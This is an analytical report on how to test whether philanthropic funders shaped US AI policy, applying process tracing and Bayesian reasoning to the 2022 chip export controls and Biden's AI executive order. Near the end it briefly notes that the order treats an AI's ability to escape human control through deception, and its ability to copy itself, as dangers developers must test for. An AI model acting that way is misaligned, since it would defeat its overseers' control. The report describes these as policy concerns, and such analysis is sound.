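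Companies also benefit when regulators do not know about their gifts. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wanted to keep the company "in the background" so that information from its grantees would stay credible. Coefficient publishes many of its grants, so an official can usually discover the connection, although a busy official may not check. The purpose of its grants is also more open, because a grant to an AI policy institute is meant to affect policy. By comparison, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

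Corporate and ideological donors also choose different recipients. A church or a dental association has a mission that may conflict with a corporate donor's interests, so the donor has a position to change. An ideological donor that relies on selective amplification funds groups that already agree with it, so a study of edited reports could miss most of its influence.

Coefficient could help researchers test its influence by giving them confidential access to its funding decisions. They could compare the recommendations of institutes it narrowly chose to fund with those of similar institutes it narrowly rejected, both before and after the decision. There may be too few AI policy institutes to detect a small effect, but the study could still show whether rejected institutes changed their recommendations or kept them and had fewer staff to present them.

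## How can the explanations be tested in a single policy episode?

There may be too few AI policy institutes to measure a funder's effect statistically, so much of the evidence has to come from policy episodes, which are single decisions such as an executive order or a bill. Political scientists often explain single decisions by process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which researchers select and analyse in light of their questions and hypotheses. A researcher works out which steps each rival explanation implies, then checks drafts, emails, dates and testimony to see which occurred.

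### Four possible main causes

The expert-consensus and funder-influence accounts are too broad to test in a single policy episode because each covers several chains of events. Four narrower explanations are easier to compare. Expert persuasion means that officials change their views because experts are knowledgeable and agree with one another. Funder direction means that a funder changes what researchers advise, while selective amplification means that a funder gives more staff and access to people it already agrees with. Decision-maker demand means that officials already want a policy and use experts to design or justify it. This last explanation fits neither broad account, since a think tank may be useful to officials without changing what they want.

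| | Expert persuasion | Funder direction | Selective amplification | Decision-maker demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials change their view after hearing the experts | The institute changes its advice after a grant, or once it hopes for one | The advice predates the grant, and staff and access grow afterwards | Officials settle on the policy before consulting the institute |
| Who first proposed the measure | Experts, with or without grants | The funder, or the institute once it knew the funder's wishes | Researchers whom the funder later supported | Officials or their own advisers |
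| Agreement outside the funded network | Broad, and earlier than the decision | Little, or only after the funder's money spreads | Divided, with officials hearing mostly one side | No clear prediction |
| Departures from the funder's interests | Common where the evidence points that way | Rare | Occasional, mostly on details | Common where officials and the funder want different things |
| If the money stops | Experts keep their advice, and officials still value it | The institute drops or changes its advice | The advice stays the same, but fewer people present it | Officials find other experts |
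| If the government changes | The policy survives if new officials accept the evidence | The institute keeps its advice while the funder's wishes stay the same | The policy survives if the funder's experts keep their access | The policy lapses unless the new officials want it too |

Persuasion and amplification are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because both involve sincere experts with long-held views. The best evidence is usually the opinion of qualified people who have never received the funder's money. If most of them supported a measure early, an official who consulted the field at random would have heard much the same advice. But a researcher has to decide in advance who counts as unfunded. People who trained on a grant five years ago or hope to win one next year are doubtful cases.

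The test also has to define the funder's interests. A rule that costs AI developers money would hurt a donor who owns shares in them, but the same donor might want the rule out of worry about catastrophe. An institute that recommended it would then be acting against the donor's financial interests while serving the donor's goals.

Changes in funding are most informative when they are unrelated to the advice. The FTX Future Fund, for example, collapsed in November 2022 along with the exchange behind it. If enough of its grantees worked on policy, comparing their recommendations before and after the collapse would be a fairly clean test of direction. Changes of government are harder to interpret. A policy that survives under officials who never asked for it is good evidence against pure demand, but a repeal is consistent with nearly every explanation, since new officials can reject sound advice.

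### Van Evera's four tests

Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, judges a test by two properties of its prediction. A prediction is certain if the evidence must appear when the explanation is true. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same evidence. Combining these properties gives four kinds of test.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation funds an institute that recommends requiring AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and a ministry adopts the rule.

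| Test | Certainty | Uniqueness | Prediction in the invented case | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | Low | Low | Persuasion: the institute's director met the minister a month before the decision | A meeting helps persuasion slightly, and its absence hurts slightly |
| Hoop | High | Low | Direction: the foundation was already funding AI work when the institute first recommended the rule | If it was not, direction fails; if it was, direction remains possible |
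| Smoking gun | Low | High | Direction: the foundation emailed the institute to ask for the rule, and the next draft included it | The email strongly supports direction, but its absence proves little |
| Doubly decisive | High | High | Demand: a complete, dated log shows that the minister chose the rule before any expert raised it | An early entry confirms demand, and a later one rules it out |

Doubly decisive tests are rare. Few ministers keep such a log, and one who did might record her decision well after making it. Van Evera regrets that most predictions offer only straw-in-the-wind tests, which can strengthen or weaken an explanation but can't settle whether it is right.

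Researchers often disagree about how certain a prediction is. Some historians attribute the Spanish-American War of 1898 to American leaders who plotted to seize the Philippines. Others object that these leaders' diaries and letters never mention a plot, and the first group replies that good conspirators leave no records. The same disagreement can arise when researchers find no email from a foundation. If the foundation's staff normally discuss drafts by telephone, the lack of an email means little. If they comment on every draft in writing and the researcher has all the correspondence, the lack of an email is close to a failed hoop test.

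Researchers also dispute whether a piece of evidence is unique to one explanation. In December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders held a meeting that some historians treat as proof of a German plot to start a major war. Critics answer that the Kaiser often said things he did not mean. In a policy case, a foundation's internal memo claiming credit for a new law may not be the smoking gun it looks like, because grant officers who want to keep their budget have reason to write such a memo even if the grant did nothing.

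Collier adapts the tests from Bennett's *Process Tracing and Causal Inference* (2010) and classifies them by whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient, or both. Passing a hoop test is necessary, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can serve as a different kind of test depending on what the researcher already knows.

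### Weighing evidence with probabilities

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four categories are unnecessary because evidence can support an explanation more or less strongly. They suggest that researchers assume each explanation in turn is true and judge how probable the evidence would then be, a probability called the likelihood. The evidence favours the explanation with the higher likelihood, and the ratio between the two likelihoods measures how strongly.

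One example is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield attributed the reform to the president's linking the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, which made it politically damaging for the right-wing opposition to defend. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered the same measure in several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted.

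This testimony is strong evidence against the rival explanation that Chile's institutions encourage parties to cooperate, because the institutions were the same during the earlier failures. It is only weak evidence against another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters held fewer of the subsidised assets by 2005, because that would also explain why resistance faded.

Persuasion is better tested against direction and amplification separately than against "funder influence" as a whole. If an institute made a recommendation before it received any money, that would be surprising if funders direct recommendations but quite normal if they amplify existing ones. A single figure for both would hide this difference.

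Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the probability each explanation had at the start:

New probability of a cause = (old probability × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of old probability × likelihood for all the causes)

The next table applies the rule to the reporting requirement. **Every probability in it is invented.** The ministry's text closely matches the institute's report, the institute made its recommendation before receiving the grant, and experts the foundation did not fund supported the requirement before the ministry acted.

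| | Persuasion | Direction | Amplification | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the matching text | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood that the recommendation predates the grant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability after these two findings | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of earlier support from unfunded experts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
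| Probability after all three findings | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

For the first two findings, the products are 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 for persuasion, 0.04 for direction, 0.16 for amplification and 0.05 for demand. They add up to 0.41, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table. The matching text is less likely under demand because officials who had already chosen a rule would often write the text themselves. The early recommendation makes direction unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because an institute can shape its advice to attract a funder.

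These two findings weaken direction considerably but leave persuasion and amplification equally plausible. Evidence that a rule copies a funded institute's report therefore does not show that the funder mattered. If the advice came before the grant, that counts only against direction. The support from unfunded experts distinguishes persuasion from amplification.

Even then, the result is far from decisive, because the last finding is only four times as likely under persuasion as under amplification. Fairfield and Charman express such ratios in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and they suggest about 30, or a thousand to one, for decisive evidence. They note that Bennett's well-known illustration of a smoking-gun test also has a ratio of only 4, which they consider too weak to be called a smoking gun.

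The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Fairfield and Charman recommend using equal probabilities when there is no good reason to favour an explanation, or repeating the calculation with several sets of starting probabilities. A reader who began with 0.55 for amplification and 0.15 for each of the other causes would end with 0.46 for persuasion and 0.42 for amplification. With the same evidence, this reader's probabilities would change a lot, but the two leading explanations would be too close to settle the question.

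### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four causes was the main cause. But a grant could give an expert access to a minister, and the expert could then persuade her. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can overlap or operate together. If they do, evidence for persuasion need not count against amplification.

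Fairfield and Charman's remedy is to list mixed causes as separate hypotheses. For a president who might have acted for voters, for private gain or for both, they propose five hypotheses that range from mostly one motive to mostly the other. In the invented case, a researcher could add "the grant gave sincere experts access, and they persuaded officials who would not otherwise have met them", but would then have to assign new starting probabilities and repeat the calculation. This mixed cause would probably fit the matching text and the early recommendation as well as pure persuasion does, and many real episodes may resemble it more closely than they resemble any of the original four.

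The calculation also assumes that, once the cause is known, none of the three findings makes another more or less likely. This is doubtful here because the unfunded experts may have supported the rule after reading the institute's early report. The researcher should therefore estimate the likelihood of each new finding given both the cause and the findings already counted. If the early report raises the likelihood of outside support under amplification from 0.2 to 0.5, and nothing else changes, the probability of persuasion falls from 0.67 to 0.53 and the probability of amplification rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

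Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that nobody can assign exact probabilities to most political evidence, so the numbers can make vague judgements look more precise than they are. In their experience, a day or two of intensive workshops is not enough to learn the method. Their appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), replaced the named tests in Fairfield's earlier article with explicit probabilities. Its analysis of one case was longer than the article, which covered four.

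Specialists do not fully agree on whether the effort is worthwhile. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends the approach against doubts about the effort it requires and its use of mutually exclusive hypotheses. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* is more cautious, concluding that the approach "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving causal inference.

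According to Fairfield and Charman, its most convincing use is to find out where people disagree. Two readers of the invented case might accept every fact and still reach different conclusions because one thinks funders mainly amplify minority views and the other thinks they often back popular ones. The second reader would reject the likelihood of 0.2 for amplification. The two readers could then look for evidence about which experts funders usually support, which would be more productive than arguing about influence in general.

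### A procedure for one episode

Researchers can follow the same reasoning without using numbers.

1. Fix the outcome. Write down the exact provision, its date and the level of influence in question, from getting a topic discussed to securing adoption. List the rival causes and their predictions before reading the records, so that the predictions cannot adapt to what the records contain.
2. Date the drafts and grants on a single timeline. Include the first contact between the institute and the funder, the grant application, the award and any renewal, along with every draft, meeting and official statement. The date of the award alone can mislead, because an institute may adjust its work while it is still applying.
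3. Compare the texts. Check the final provision against the institute's drafts, officials' own drafts and earlier documents by unfunded authors. Standard phrases mean little, but an unusual threshold or a copied mistake is good evidence of borrowing, since two authors are unlikely to arrive at it separately.
4. Interview both sides. Speak to officials who supported the measure and officials who opposed it, to current and former staff of the institute, and to applicants whom the funder rejected.
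5. Seek failed proposals. Find out what else the institute and its funder wanted from the same officials, and what happened to it.
6. Ask what would have happened without the institute, and then ask the same about the grant.

When Fairfield and Charman analyse interviews, they treat the fact that someone made a claim as the evidence, and judge how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. An official who says an institute's research convinced her might say the same if she had already decided, because deferring to experts looks better than overruling them. CSET and RAND have both denied that funders influence their analysis. An institute has good reason to deny this whether or not it is true, so the denials barely change the odds between the explanations. If a funder's staff admitted that they had asked for a different conclusion, that would be much stronger evidence,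 because the admission would embarrass them.

Van Evera also advises researchers to test every link in a causal chain. In the invented case, a grant might pay for a specialist, who briefs the ministry, which then adopts the rule. This chain contains six testable claims. Three are its direct links, and the other three are that the grant led to the briefing, that the specialist's appointment led to the rule, and that the grant led to the rule. A timeline can refute any of these claims by showing that the supposed cause came after its effect. For example, the grant may have paid for the specialist, but she may have taken up the post after the ministry had settled the text.

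Van Evera's *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* also recommends checking whether the general theory behind an explanation holds. If grants did not generally change what institutes recommend, a claim that a grant did so in one episode would need unusually good direct evidence. The research on corporate gifts to charities is relevant because it found only weak signs that money changed what the recipients argued.

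Van Evera warns that a valid explanation can fail a test when an opposing force hides its effect. A funded institute whose proposal loses to a much larger lobbying campaign may still have persuaded several officials or softened the final terms. Success under the same conditions would suggest considerable influence. Failed proposals are most useful when they had the same funder and faced similar opposition, because they show how often the funder's support leads to adoption.

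### Thinking about what would have happened otherwise

Dowding observes that evidence about what caused a single event always involves claims about what would have happened under different conditions. Such claims are speculative, but some are easier to defend than others. A researcher can check whether another department was already drafting the same rule, whether the ministry had its own technical staff, and what similar governments did where the institute was not active.

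The effect of the institute can differ from the effect of the grant. Suppose a specialist at the institute supplied an idea that nobody else had, and the ministry would have done nothing without it. If she would have given the same advice from a university post without the grant, the grant made little difference, and persuasion is the better explanation. If she would have left the field without the grant, her persuasion of the ministry depended on the funder's choice.

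A third possibility is that several unfunded experts would soon have given the same advice. In that case, the institute and its funder changed little except perhaps the rule's date or wording. That is still influence, because an early rule can affect investments and later laws, but much less than critics or admirers usually claim.

### The records a researcher needs

| Record | What it can help to establish | Main difficulty |
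|---|---|---|
| Grant applications, award letters, renewals and rejections | Whether the funder asked for changes, and whom it turned down | Funders seldom publish them in full |
| Successive drafts with comments and edit histories | Who introduced a recommendation, and when | Institutes usually keep them private |
| Officials' calendars, emails and briefing notes | Whether officials held their view before meeting the experts | Officials may discuss sensitive matters by telephone |
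| Payroll and secondment agreements | Who paid the people who worked on the text | Money can pass through an intermediary |
| Earlier papers, testimony and public comments by unfunded experts | Whether people outside the network agreed before the decision | Past grants can make "unfunded" hard to define |
| Bills and proposals that failed | How often the institute and its funder lose | Many ideas die before anyone publishes them |

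The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress or private foundations, and agencies can often withhold drafts. A study that relies on public records, such as published grants and job histories, will therefore find amplification more easily than direction, even if both are common.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to study only successes. Suppose a ministry adopts one in ten proposals, whoever makes them. An institute that submits 50 will have about five adopted, and a report that describes only those five will make it look influential. Critics can make the same mistake by listing only the funder's victories. Van Evera calls a related habit "arguing by example", and accepts examples as evidence only if they roughly represent all the relevant cases or are detailed enough to form a proper case study.

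A common cause can also look like influence. In Van Evera's example, sales of mittens and snow blowers rise together because of winter, and neither causes the other. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have been a common cause in AI policy, since it gave donors a reason to fund more work and officials a reason to seek more advice. Grants and new rules could then increase together even if the grants had no effect on the rules.

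An institute may claim credit for a law in its annual report, a journalist may repeat the claim, and an official may later recall it from the article. A researcher who counts these as three pieces of evidence will be too confident in the claim, because the journalist and the official are mostly repeating what the institute said about itself.

Van Evera also advises judging each theory on its own merits, even when related theories have failed, so evidence against direction should not count as evidence against amplification.

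No evidence could disprove some versions of these explanations. A critic might treat an institute's agreement with its funder as proof of control, and its disagreement as an attempt to look independent. The expert-consensus account has the same weakness if its defenders blame every failure on politics. Before anyone opens the records, both sides should have to state which finding would change their minds.

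## What did embedded think-tank staff contribute to Biden's chip controls and AI executive order?

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced computer chips in October 2022 and issued an executive order on AI a year later. Critics credit both decisions partly to embedded staff, who work in government while an outside organization pays them. This explanation fits the chip controls better, because a researcher on leave from CSET worked on them in the White House, whereas RAND reportedly supplied drafts of the executive order from outside government.

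### How outside bodies place people in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofit organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) explains that the lender typically keeps paying the specialist's salary and benefits. The agency can agree to repay some or all of the cost, so public money may still fund a person on an outside payroll. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the Act as covering fellows in Congress too. However, the Act's definition of a federal agency does not name the offices of members or committees, and congressional fellowships rest mainly on House and Senate rules.

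Several nonprofits run such fellowships. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. A former House staffer founded it, modelling it on a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. One fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, came from a think tank and helped a Senate committee draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme for small businesses. Another, Victoria Houed, helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She found that seniority and committee seats mattered more in Congress than good ideas, so a fellow's influence probably depends heavily on which office she joins.

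### The Horizon Institute

Of these programmes, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has the closest ties to Coefficient. It grew out of a fellowship that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, advertised in its own name in 2021. Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot founded Horizon as a separate nonprofit in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

Coefficient set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an aggregator's summary of tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts for other donors, so the filings do not show who chose to support Horizon, and Coefficient's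 share could be higher than 39%. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked him in 2023 how much of Horizon's current money came from Coefficient.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. According to a Rutgers listing, their salaries range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, with funding for one or two years. In October 2023, fellows were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. His office would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.

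Horizon says it does not select fellows for their beliefs about catastrophic risk. The 2021 advertisement was for people with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, and applicants had to write a short statement of motivation. A version from August 2022 mentioned candidates who shared Coefficient's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped this wording. Selective amplification works even without a test of belief, because an advertisement like this will attract many people who already worry about those risks.

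Coefficient's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it "did not play an active role" in choosing, training or placing the early fellows. The advertisement suggests otherwise, since it describes outside advisers helping Coefficient assess applications and makes renewals depend on Coefficient's agreement. Levine said that Horizon's founders first ran the programme as consultants to Coefficient. Both accounts could be true if the consultants made the decisions in Coefficient's name, but applicants would have had little way of knowing that.

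Two specialists in congressional ethics objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft legislation that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide Coefficient's role. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only appeared independent.

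Horizon mainly replies that it does not control fellows or pursue particular policies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) states that fellows choose which offices to approach, and that the office they join supervises and directs their work. Several congressional offices told Politico much the same about their own fellows. This is a fair answer to the charge that funders direct the fellows, but it does little to answer Skaggs, who was asking for disclosure. Stretton's rule would be hard to apply, because a foundation that sends doctors to Congress usually has opinions about health policy too.

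There is also good evidence that congressional offices wanted this help. Coefficient's 2021 advertisement reported that 100 offices had competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019. TechCongress fellows received seven offers each in 2020. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that under 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Founders Pledge funds AI safety work, so it is sympathetic to these fellowships, but it also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, later one of their leading critics, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

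Horizon probably contributed little to the chip controls, because its first executive-branch fellows were due to start in spring or summer 2022, only months before the rules appeared. No published account names a Horizon fellow as an author of the executive order. Horizon more plausibly influenced bills in Congress during this period.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse. The rules also limited the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China.

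The 2022 controls on China are easy to confuse with the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have capped AI chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 but left the 2022 controls in place at the time. The Washington Examiner treats the two as one policy. It credits a CSET researcher with a role in restricting exports to China, then reports that Trump's officials rescinded the rule restricting chip exports.

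In 2020, CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed restricting exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would keep depending on imported chips. Democracies could then refuse chips to particular Chinese users, such as the armed forces. The 2022 equipment restrictions closely follow this reasoning. The restrictions on chips went further by cutting off nearly all Chinese buyers of the best chips, which gave China a stronger reason to make its own.

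Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He used the Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in April 2026. Matheny asked Buchanan to help with the administration's AI policy. The news outlet Semafor later called him one of the "key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports.

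Georgetown University, which houses CSET, kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits during his assignment, and the federal government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers ultimately paid him. The documents support the claim that one former CSET leader recruited another, but not the stronger claim that Coefficient paid for a White House official. Coefficient's grants had earlier paid for the centre where both men worked. Buchanan was on leave from a Georgetown professorship, so he might have had some reason not to offend the university's donors, but there is no sign that this affected his advice.

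Buchanan told the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. His denial proves little, but the monthly reimbursements are stronger evidence, and they favour him. The Examiner presents the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest but concedes that the men's ties to CSET do not show that donors dictated their views.

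American officials had wanted to limit China's access to chips for years. The Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015, four years before CSET opened. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

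This history strongly supports decision-maker demand as an explanation, since officials wanted limits on chips before CSET advised them. But Sullivan gave his speech after Matheny and Buchanan had joined the White House, so they could have helped change his mind about how large a lead to seek. The idea may also have come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021. Matheny was a member, so the commission was not fully independent of CSET.

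Chipmakers had much to lose from the controls. Nvidia warned in August 2022 that new licence requirements could affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter. The American chip industry's trade association later asked the administration not to add restrictions, but the administration tightened the rules in October 2023. If policy depended only on which industry had the most money, this would not have happened. The controls are easier to explain if security officials were determined to have them.

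The financial interests of Coefficient's donors also explain little. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep export controls. But in October 2022 Anthropic was a young company with no released product, and its position three years later is weak evidence of what caused the rules. Concern about AI risk is a more plausible reason for Coefficient to want the controls than profit, since they might slow one group of developers. Even that motive is uncertain, because export controls can also intensify a race between countries.

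The best place to look for Buchanan's influence would be the technical details, because even officials who only wanted to be tough on China would have needed someone to decide which chips to cover. The 2022 rules restricted chips based on both their computing speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a modified chip whose slower connections put it outside the limits. Whoever chose those two criteria influenced what China could buy for the next year, even if the main decision belonged to Sullivan and the president.

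### RAND and the executive order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered AI across the federal government. RAND's critics focus on Section 4, which deals with safety and security. The dates of RAND's grants and proposals are reasonably clear.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny, now RAND's president, tells a Senate committee that AI threatens national security and outpaces policy |
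| April | Coefficient gives RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk |
| 19 April | Jeff Alstott of RAND circulates a licensing proposal that he has already shared with about 40 congressional staff |
| May | Coefficient gives RAND another $10 million, for biosecurity |
| 19 September | Alstott recommends six measures to a Senate subcommittee |
| October | Coefficient gives RAND a further $10.5 million |
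| 30 October | Biden signs the order |

Matheny (2023) had already made the general case for government action in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* before the April grant, so the grant did not create his concern, although he might have known it was coming. Open Philanthropy explained a later gift to RAND by praising Matheny's earlier work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. That is fairly direct evidence that the funder was choosing a person whose record it liked.

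Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had helped particularly with Section 4 of the executive order. Cruz repeated this in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped draft the order, while a RAND spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements could all be true, because Matheny may have left the work to his staff, and RAND may have written its recommendations as draft text. They differ mainly over how much of the final wording came from RAND.

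Alstott told senators in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) that he had worked in the White House science office and on the National Security Council before joining RAND. RAND also ran four research centres for the federal government. Either connection could have led officials to consider his ideas even without Coefficient's money. By 2023 Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI, so officials had at least one in-house specialist who could judge RAND's proposals.

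### Did Biden adopt all six recommendations?

The text of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) does not support Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony.

| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Owners must report large clusters; planned rules would make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers | Partly adopted |
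| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should have to keep them secure | Developers above the same threshold must report their security measures | Threshold adopted, security duty not |
| Independent assessors should check advanced models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests | Not adopted |
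| Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour; an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | Not adopted |
| Sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines should have to know their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers | Partly adopted |
| Sellers should have to screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no minimum length | Partly adopted |

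Four recommendations appear in the order in a weaker or narrower form, and two are missing. On a generous reading, the duty to report test results is a small part of the independent assessment that Alstott wanted. But he compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency can refuse approval. The order gave nobody the power to stop a model's training or release.

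That was close to the licensing Alstott had argued for in April. Officials could have agreed with him and still lacked the legal power to require it, so the absence of licensing is weaker evidence that he failed to persuade them than it seems. Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A full licensing system would probably have needed a new law from Congress.

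The gene-synthesis provisions were stronger than the word "encourage" suggests. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require their grantees to buy synthetic genetic material only from companies that followed the framework. A company could ignore the framework, but it would lose federally funded customers. Alstott had wanted a direct legal requirement. Biden's officials accepted his aim but used a different method.

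The closest match between the two texts is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Alstott used this number six weeks before the order appeared, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. He described the threshold as several times larger than any existing system, and anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models could easily have chosen the same one. Alstott might also have taken it from White House officials whom RAND was already advising.

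Other numbers in the order differ from Alstott's testimony. The order covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of the time, managed about 10^15 at a precision common in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Counting faster but less precise arithmetic lowers that to between 25,000 and 50,000, still well above Alstott's figure of 10,000. The order also set a stricter threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which his testimony does not mention. Either RAND's private drafts differed from its public advice or other people supplied these numbers.

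### What came from other communities

Most of the order's general principles have little to do with catastrophic risk. They include support for workers and collective bargaining, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and competition. Biden also wanted to attract foreign AI specialists by speeding up visa processing. The order lists the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* among the steps it builds on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, was one of the academics who feared that Coefficient's network would push present harms off the agenda.

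Congress had also heard from both camps, though unevenly. Venkatasubramanian and Matheny both testified at the March hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, submitted a statement. But two of the three witnesses listed for the September hearing (U.S. Senate, 2023), Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, came from institutes that Coefficient funded. The subcommittee dealt with emerging threats, so it was always likely to invite security specialists.

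Senator Mitt Romney said that the September testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His wording suggests that Alstott and the other witnesses strengthened a fear he already had. Congress did not write the order, so his reaction is weak evidence of whom the White House found persuasive.

Section 4 shows more influence from people who worry about catastrophe. Under the order's definition, one sign of a dangerous model is the ability to escape human control through deception. Developers also had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. RAND could have supplied these ideas, but so could OpenAI, Anthropic or METR, which all discussed such dangers in 2023.

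### Cruz's other claims

Coefficient was never a corporate foundation like Google.org, although Cruz's letter calls it the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its funds came mainly from a Facebook fortune, and it gave money to OpenAI. Its ties to the companies are personal, and the grant records contain a better example than any in the letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND. He was on Anthropic's board that same month, though Levine said he had no financial interest in the company.

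In September 2023, weeks before Biden signed the order, Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and he had no financial stake. That still leaves a conflict of loyalties, though not a financial one. The order placed new reporting duties on developers such as Anthropic but did not create a licensing system that would keep smaller rivals out.

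Cruz also understated Coefficient's support. He put its 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, the sum of the April and October grants. If the biosecurity grant that Politico reported in May was separate, the total was about $26 million.

He exaggerated the order's reach by claiming that officials could monitor every company developing an AI model. The reporting duties covered only potentially dangerous general-purpose models, and the initial computing threshold was above anything that then existed. His claim that the order would decide what Americans could see and share online has even less support in Section 4. Its content provisions deal mainly with labels for AI-generated material, proof that government content is genuine, and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.

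### The same tests for both decisions

| Test | Chip controls | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
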